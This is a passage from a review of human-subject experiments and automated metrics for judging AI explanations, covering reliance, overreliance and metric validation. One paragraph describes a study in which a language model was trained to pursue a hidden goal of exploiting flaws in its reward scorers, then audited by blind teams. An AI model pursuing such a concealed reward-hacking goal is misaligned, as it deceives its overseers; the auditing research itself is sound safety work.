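| Task | What participants do | Standard for a right answer |
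|---|---|---|
| Choosing between explanations | Read "approved because of steady income" and "approved because of long residence", and pick the better one | None |
| Forward simulation | Study some decisions and their explanations, then predict the decision for a new applicant | The model's decision |
| Counterfactual simulation | Read why an applicant got a loan, then predict the decision if the applicant lost their steady income | The model's decision |
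| Finding model errors | Judge whether the model was right to approve an applicant | Whether the applicant repaid |
| Deciding with AI advice | See the model's recommendation, then decide about the loan themselves | Whether the applicant repaid |

Doshi-Velez and Kim described a version of counterfactual simulation in which participants say what they would change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed participants an edited input and asked them to predict the output, a task that is easier to run on a large scale.

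Asking people to choose between explanations is the cheapest task to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that researchers often ask which explanation is "better" without saying what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a model may need every detail, while a person who wants help with one decision may prefer a shorter, less exact explanation.

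Simulation has a definite right answer, but participants can often reach it without the explanation. The loan model approves six of the eight possible applicants, so anyone who always predicts "approve" scores 75%. An experimenter can prevent this by testing equal numbers of approvals and refusals. If a model is usually right, participants who know lending can also predict most of its decisions by working out the right ones themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore used as many cases where the model was wrong as where it was right. In their forward test, participants saw explanations only for inputs they were not tested on, because many explanations reveal the output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability.

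### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and repeated their predictions.

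Before they saw any explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1). A method that shows the most similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1). The intervals for all other results included zero.

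The evidence for the two successes is weak, and so is the evidence against the rest. Hase and Bansal report 20 such estimates, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no method worked. Most of the intervals extend about 10 points in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, although scores rose so little with most methods that practice probably didn't matter much.

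A correct explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for this rating. Participants then had to predict the rating after "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The rule did not help them because it covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet". Similarly, the sufficient subset {D} guarantees approval for applicants with low debt but gives no information about an applicant whose debt is no longer low.

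Much larger experiments have tested models that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. All participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

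In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients followed theirs, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth, it returned among people who got no warning about unusual combinations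 of rooms, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

### The comparisons a decision study needs

When people decide with AI advice, they can make two opposite mistakes. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a, and that people follow right advice with probability p and wrong advice with probability q. For a yes/no decision, their accuracy is

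accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q).

An explanation that makes people follow all advice more often raises both p and q. If the AI is right most of the time, this can improve accuracy even though nobody has become better at spotting bad advice. Experimenters therefore need to report p and q separately.

For numerical estimates, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice was about the same whether people had a simple model they could read or a complex one with hidden coefficients.

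The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on the comparison group. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected earlier studies in which explanations appeared to help. The table shows four of them. Predictions of the risk of low blood oxygen are scored on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
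|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Every result in the last column is an improvement over the person alone, but the AI alone did even better. A hospital may have good reasons to keep a doctor in charge anyway, but it should know how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

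Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because that requires a group that gets the same AI advice without explanations. The study of low blood oxygen didn't have such a group. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the study's five anaesthesiologists may have benefited from the model's risk score and not from the explanations.

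Bansal and colleagues included all the comparisons in an experiment with 1,626 crowd workers. Participants classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They also paid accuracy bonuses that participants could not earn in full by copying the AI.

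On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88% of the time. With about 100 people in each group, this result makes a benefit of more than about one percentage point from highlighting unlikely. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and replacing the AI's highlights with ones that a researcher had chosen by hand didn't help.

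The overall averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to trust it less.

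### Persuasive explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can find image classifiers' errors, in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed to a prediction, they accepted 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they accepted 54% to 63% of the wrong ones.

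The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the researchers had hidden the names of the bird species to stop participants from using prior knowledge.

A harder task avoids part of this problem. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with an explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they succeeded 71% of the time when the model's top prediction was right. When it was wrong, they succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the heat maps failed in the cases where people most needed help.

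Language models can persuade people with fluent text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. An explanation here means details that support the answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it.

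The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the right answer. The last two combine those figures for Theta's actual accuracy of 50% and for a hypothetical AI that is right 90% of the time.

| Added to the answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
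| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow the AI's answers more often whether they were right or wrong, while sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. The drop from 21.8% to 17.2% could by itself be due to chance, but the effect of explanations on accuracy clearly differed depending on whether the AI was right.

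The last column assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which they might not. It does show that sources alone are best for an AI that is often wrong, while adding an explanation is better for one that is usually right. In every row, people would do much worse than the 90% they could get by accepting every answer.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which gave people a reason to doubt the answer. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it was consistent. This result comes from only three questions, and the contradictions were accidental, so the questions may have differed in other ways. The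 sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might have made wrong answers more convincing.

### Ratings can point the wrong way

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the study of meals in the earlier table, compared two kinds of explanation on two tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed four meals the AI considered similar.

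In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simplified substitute for real use. They knew the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. This time 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants gave the right answer 48% of the time with lists of ingredients and 63% of the time with similar meals. A developer who relied on preferences from the real task would have picked the explanation that led to more overreliance.

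The likely reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output, but can make their own decision without reading it closely. Participants in the proxy experiment found the lists more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people in the real task avoided this effort by accepting the advice.

Overall, people who got explanations in this experiment were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who got advice alone, a statistically significant difference. But only 19 people got advice alone, and the statistical test treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers did repeat both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

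Other studies also found that people's ratings don't always match their performance. Hase and Bansal's participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for finding helpful explanations. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple, readable model but didn't follow it more closely. Ratings still matter for some purposes, because people have to be willing to use a tool to benefit from it, but they can't replace a measure of performance.

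### Professionals at work

Even professionals can misunderstand explanations of models. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools on data with planted faults, such as missing values and duplicate records, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the tools' charts meant. The interviews had no comparison group, so they show misuse but not whether the data scientists would have found more faults without the tools.

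Two studies of fraud detection show how much an experiment's design can affect its results. Both used a real online shop's model, which passes transactions of intermediate risk to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) resampled these transactions so that half were fraudulent, had three professional analysts review them, and reported that explanations improved accuracy.

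Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts for new transactions and made the task more realistic. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the shop's real data, and analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. Instead of accuracy, the researchers measured how much revenue the decisions lost:

percent dollar regret = 1 − (expected revenue from the analysts' decisions) / (revenue if every decision were right).

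This measure can rank performance differently from accuracy. In terms of accuracy, blocking ten legitimate $20 orders counts as ten errors and approving one fraudulent $2,000 order counts as one, although the fraudulent order costs the shop far more. The researchers also increased every condition to 500 transactions and added random and irrelevant explanations as controls. If real explanations do no better than random ones, any apparent benefit must come from something other than their content.

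The study found no evidence that SHAP, LIME or a third method worked better than the model's score alone. Several parts of the design changed at once, so the comparison can't show which change removed the earlier benefit.

Doctors have also taken part in larger trials. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI advice came either from a standard model or from one deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the advice.

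| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted regions that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a chance to notice the fault. But the heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy by only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

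Heat maps worked better in the two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. All participants had AI advice, and some also had a heat map that marked the suspicious area. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). This is strong evidence that explanations can help professionals, because the comparison group had the same AI without the heat maps.

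A more recent trial with doctors supports the same conclusion. Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose possible melanomas with an AI that explained its advice in the terms dermatologists use. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they received the same advice without explanations. In an earlier study by the same group, such explanations increased 116 dermatologists' confidence and trust but not their accuracy.

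Fok and Weld (2023) argue that the results are mixed because explanations improve decisions only if they make it easier to check whether the advice is right. An inspector can use a heat map to find the spot where a scratch might be and then see whether it is there. A fraud analyst can see from a list of SHAP values which features raised the score, but still has to work out whether the buyer is a thief. The sources in the experiment with Theta also fit this account, since people could open them and check the facts. The clinicians' heat maps fit it less well, because doctors could see that the maps marked the wrong region, yet most still followed the advice.

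Finding a fault inside a model is a different task from deciding whether to accept its advice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that scored its answers during training. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that could inspect its internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

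This is one of the most realistic tests of whether interpretability helps with a safety problem, but it can't isolate the value of explanations. The successful teams used features from sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model in the ordinary way. No team had the data without the internal tools, so the data alone might have been enough. The test involved only four teams and one model, so it shows that such an audit can succeed but not how often.

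### Pooling the results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

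That last finding comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants. A smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) compared AI advice with and without explanations more directly and also found no significant effect on performance. Explanations could still help factory inspectors and mislead people who answer trivia questions, with the two effects averaging out to near zero. But a developer can't assume a benefit without testing for it.

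### Limits of these experiments

A study can look larger than it is when each participant gives many answers. The three fraud analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each condition. More transactions give a better estimate of how these three people work, but reveal little about other analysts. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) likewise evaluated a tool for comparing explanations with three specialists, who found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. Even if all three experts in a study succeed with a tool, the success rate among all experts could plausibly be as low as 30%.

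Lay participants are the right choice if the explanation is for loan applicants or people who ask a chatbot about their health, but they are a poor substitute for specialists. Kim, Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a better test of their bird classifiers would involve bird experts who had a real use for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so their results may not apply to people who know enough to question an explanation.

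Experimenters also have to turn an explanation into something that people can use, so they test their own version as much as the method. One image model in the HIVE studies made predictions with a tree of 511 decision points, using up to 10 for each image. This overwhelmed people in a pilot, so participants in the final study judged only the last two steps on a path. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE also hides numbers that such models use and groups the image parts in a way that the models do not. These changes could make the method look worse than it is. They could also make it look better, because few real users would get such a simplified version.

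A study's procedure can change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while they judged the fat content of meals. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals over explanations that listed ingredients, the opposite of the result when people did the same task silently. Thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations more closely. In the research on Theta's answers, people opened sources in about 26% of cases, compared with 64% in an earlier interview study where participants thought aloud while they used ChatGPT.

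Most participants spend less than half an hour with a system. A loan officer would use one for months and could learn when it tends to fail, or could stop reading the explanations. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, which allowed some learning, but sessions averaged 13 minutes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the unusual apartments last in their first experiments because people trust a model less after they see it make a mistake. A different order might have changed the results.

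Each experiment also tests particular explanations of a particular model. The apartment study used a single regression model with two features, which might have seemed too few to participants who could see all eight. Many of the other results come from image and text classifiers that are now several years old. People may well tend to accept convincing explanations of newer models too, but the size of the effect depends on how often a model is wrong and how easy its mistakes are to notice.

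### Why people should not judge faithfulness

Researchers don't ask participants in these tasks whether an explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that they shouldn't. People can't see a model's process, so they can compare an explanation of it only with their own idea of how to solve the problem, or with what they expect a model to do. Their answer therefore measures plausibility. Anyone who read Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would probably have accepted it, because that is how people learn to add.

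In interviews by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, nine of 16 participants made this mistake, taking ChatGPT's responses to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the step-by-step form of its solutions to maths problems, and others to its citations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One said that the system had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful. But even these three could not have checked whether a particular response was faithful without access to the model's internals.

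The same objection applies to reference answers that people prepare in advance, such as the words they mark in a film review. Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* that the words people consider sufficient or necessary often differ from those a trained model needs.

Simulation is less open to this objection because the right answers are the model's own outputs. If people predict new outputs better with an explanation than a control group does without it, the explanation has given them correct information about the model's behaviour on those inputs. It might still be wrong about how the model produces those outputs. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income or low debt" correctly predicts all eight loan decisions, whichever internal units a network uses to make them. A failed simulation also doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful,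 since even the loan model's correct attributions could mislead a careful reader.

Experiments with people can show whether an explanation changes what they do, and whether the change is for the better. Only the experimenter needs to know the right answer. For example, a bank could plant a known fault in a copy of its lending model, give all its loan officers the model's advice and half of them explanations as well, and count how many bad recommendations each group accepts.

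## Whether automated scores predict how well people do

A bank could score each new explanation method automatically instead of running another experiment with its loan officers, if the score predicted how well the officers would do with that method. Most papers that report automated scores assume that the scores predict people's performance. The few studies that have checked usually found a weak relationship or none, though many were too small to detect a moderate one.

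### What it takes to validate a metric

To validate a metric, researchers need a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's decision. They compute the metric on a set of explanations, give the same explanations to people who do the task, and compare the scores with people's performance. Then they repeat the comparison with methods or models that were not used to choose the metric. Without this last step, someone who tried twenty metrics could pick one that matched people's performance by chance.

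A correlation across methods compares each method's average score with the average performance of the people who used it. This helps a bank choose which method to install. A correlation across single explanations compares each explanation's score with how people did on that case, which would help the bank decide whether a particular explanation is good enough to send. A metric can correlate with performance across methods but not across single explanations. Suppose method A averages 0.8 and its users are right 80% of the time, while method B averages 0.6 and its users are right 70% of the time. The higher-scoring method is the better one here, but A's explanations that score 0.9 may help no more than those that score 0.7 if the difference between them comes from something irrelevant to the task.

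Correlations across methods need many methods, and most studies have only a few. The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n·(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's rank on the metric and its rank with people. With six methods, this is 1 − Σd²/35. A metric that puts two separate pairs of neighbours in the wrong order has Σd² = 4 and a correlation of 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders do at least that well, so a useless metric would get a correlation this strong, in one direction or the other, 3.3% of the time. For the next value down, 0.83, the figure is 5.8%, which already misses the usual 5% threshold.

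| Methods compared | Possible orders | Smallest significant correlation (5% level, two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | None, even for a perfect match |
| 4 | 24 | None, even for a perfect match |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 10 | About 3.6 million | 0.65 |

Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because it makes each method's average more precise but adds no methods. Negative results have the same weakness. If the correlation across six methods is exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8.

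### Tests with heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 online workers, 723 of whom passed the screening. Participants studied 15 images along with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. After every five images, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new images, shown without heat maps. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who never saw heat maps, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the group predicted more accurately than those people.

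The three tasks used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, one that separated two families of leaves, and one that often confused two species of fox.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
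| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues compared these figures with the methods' results on the deletion test and described the relationship as weak and possibly negative. With six methods per task, they could easily have missed a moderate positive relationship. A bigger problem for a general-purpose metric is that the rank correlation of the methods' usefulness between the husky and leaf tasks in the table is about −0.1, so even a full experiment with people on one task would have been a poor guide to the other. Some of that is chance, since the leaf scores are so close together, but a metric that always scored the same method highest would have been wrong on at least one of the tasks.

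Another automated score, which measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, was a better predictor. The more alike the regions were, the less the heat maps helped, and the foxes had the highest similarity. A heat map can show that the classifier uses the ears without showing which ear shape belongs to which fox. This could plausibly explain why no method helped with the foxes, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways.

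Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, looked at individual heat maps instead. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. For 150 correctly labelled photographs in each of two datasets, they correlated people's accuracy with three scores for how well the heat map matched a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second method on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. With 150 heat maps, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.37, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is too weak to predict people's accuracy well.

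This study didn't test any faithfulness metrics, though people often cite it against them. It measured agreement with a human-drawn box, which is a test of plausibility. The heat maps also hardly changed people's accuracy. Over all the ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the network's confidence, 72.6% with Grad-CAM added, and 72.1% with maps from a program that finds prominent objects without using the network. No score can predict a benefit that is close to zero. The remaining variation in accuracy comes mostly from the difficulty of the photograph, and a large, clear object may be easy both to recognise and to put a box around. A better test would correlate the scores with the change in accuracy that the heat map caused on the same photograph.

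In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 people tried to tell angry faces from happy ones while seeing only the pixels that an attribution method had ranked highest, from 5% to 60% of the image. The researchers gave the same masked images to the network. People did best with guided backpropagation, then LRP, then plain gradients, whereas the network's results did not separate the three methods. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the human and automated metrics are not correlated. Three methods are too few to establish that, since even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in six. The experiment does show that a person can recognise a smile from pixels that the network makes little use of.

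### Counterfactual metrics and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compares metrics with people's ratings of explanations, not with their performance on a task. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. The ratings covered perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Even a strong correlation between the metrics and these ratings would not have shown that the metrics predict performance, since ratings and performance often diverge.

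Only one of seven metrics, the trust score, correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.31). The trust score measures how much closer the counterfactual lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1. Some correlations changed sign between datasets. For example, the diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity levels. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

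It is also unclear whether higher ratings are better or worse. The answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Liedeker and colleagues interpret higher numbers as better ratings but don't mention having reversed the scale. If they didn't, every sign flips, and a high trust score went with worse ratings. The disagreement between datasets remains either way.

They then trained five types of model to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics. On counterfactuals held back from training, even the best type did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. One combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, but it was the best of 127 combinations on 25 counterfactuals. The researchers calculated that each dataset was large enough to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. They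 argue that correlations below 0.3 would be of little practical use, but the study could still have missed moderately useful metrics with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Scores designed for one task

The clearest positive results come from scores based on the same task that participants do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a program to answer the same questions as the participants, using the same information. An explanation method's score is the program's accuracy on new cases. This score measures whether the explanation contains the information the task requires, not whether it is faithful to the model.

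In one task, participants had to say whether raising the value of a certain feature would raise the model's output. In another, they had to tell whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with average values. Each group had 20 people.

| Task | Information provided | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Effect of raising a feature | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
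| Effect of raising a feature | Generalized additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Fault in the data | Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| Fault in the data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Fault in the data | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The methods that clearly did best with the program also clearly did best with people, and the best method for one task was a poor choice for the other. The program was far more accurate than the people, so its score can't be used as an estimate of theirs, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between its scores may mean nothing. In both the simulation and the experiment with people, the result for SHAP fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that, in the worst case, attributions of this kind are no better than guessing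 for questions about local changes.

Chen and colleagues also compared their program with Hase and Bansal's participants in forward simulation, and LIME came first for both. That match is less convincing because the program was given an explanation of every test case, which can reveal the output, while the participants in the forward test were not.

Automated scores and human performance have also agreed for text. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), a program and then human annotators predicted a classifier's output from a small selection of words. Both did better with words selected by the classifier's attention weights than with words selected by gradients. Even a simple count can predict performance if it counts the right feature of an explanation. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that, across tasks and subject areas, newly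 defined concepts in an explanation affected people's performance more than repeated variables did, a difference that a metric treating both as "length" would have missed.

The evidence is less clear for professionals. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) simulated the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues and, like the original, found no significant benefit from explanations. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because two noisy experiments will often both find no significant benefit. On single transactions, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the model's fraud score did.

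### Which property matters for which task

A comparison of LIME with SHAP can show which one helped, but not why. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore built attributions with chosen properties. Some had to be sparse (using few features), stable, or both, and all were as faithful as those requirements allowed. The researchers used a small decision tree to simulate the user, which produced 17 predictions about which types of explanation would work better than others. They then tested these predictions with 156 people, who made decisions about the health of imaginary aliens so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

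Faithful explanations were best for checking whether a decision had used a forbidden feature, since a sparse explanation may leave out a feature with a small effect. Stable explanations were best for predicting how a change in the input would affect the output. Suppose a lender's score rises with income overall but dips slightly between £30,000 and £31,000. For an applicant at £30,000, the most faithful local explanation is that more income lowers the score, which is true for a raise of £500 but not for one of £10,000. A stable explanation leaves out the dip and correctly implies that the larger raise would increase the score. A faithfulness score computed from tiny changes can therefore rank explanations in the wrong order for people who want to know about large changes.

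Seven of the 17 predictions held for participants as a whole, and 13 held among the better-performing half of each group. None was reversed. These results are encouraging, but the test was favourable to the predictions. Nofshin and colleagues chose models for which the properties conflict, and gave preference to questions that the simulated user had answered correctly only with the best type of explanation. Groups had a median of ten people, and selecting the top half by their results makes the differences look clearer than they would be for ordinary users.

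### Why the correlations are weak

A weak correlation between automated scores and people's performance could result from poor metrics, noisy measurements of people, too narrow a range of explanations, or a real gap between faithfulness and usefulness. Comparisons between existing methods can't easily separate these causes, because the methods also differ in appearance and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by controlling correctness directly. They showed 200 people artificial time series with a highlighted region. Depending on the group, this region had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the part that determined a simulated AI's decision. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more.

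Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but it did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So faithfulness did affect how well people did, at least on a task where they had no other information, but the effect was not linear. If the methods in a typical study all fall between 85% and 100%, their scores could differ without any visible effect on people. That narrow range would be enough to explain many of the null results. For example, the counterfactuals that Liedeker and colleagues studied all came from one method, and their average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points on the four-point scale.

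Noise is just as easy to underestimate. If a metric has no random error of its own, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in people's measured accuracy that comes from real differences between explanations. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, as few as two people saw each heat map. Suppose the chance of a right answer averages 75% and truly varies between heat maps with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two answers per heat map, the reliability is about 0.35. A perfect metric would then show a correlation of only 0.59, and an observed 0.22 would correspond to a true 0.37.

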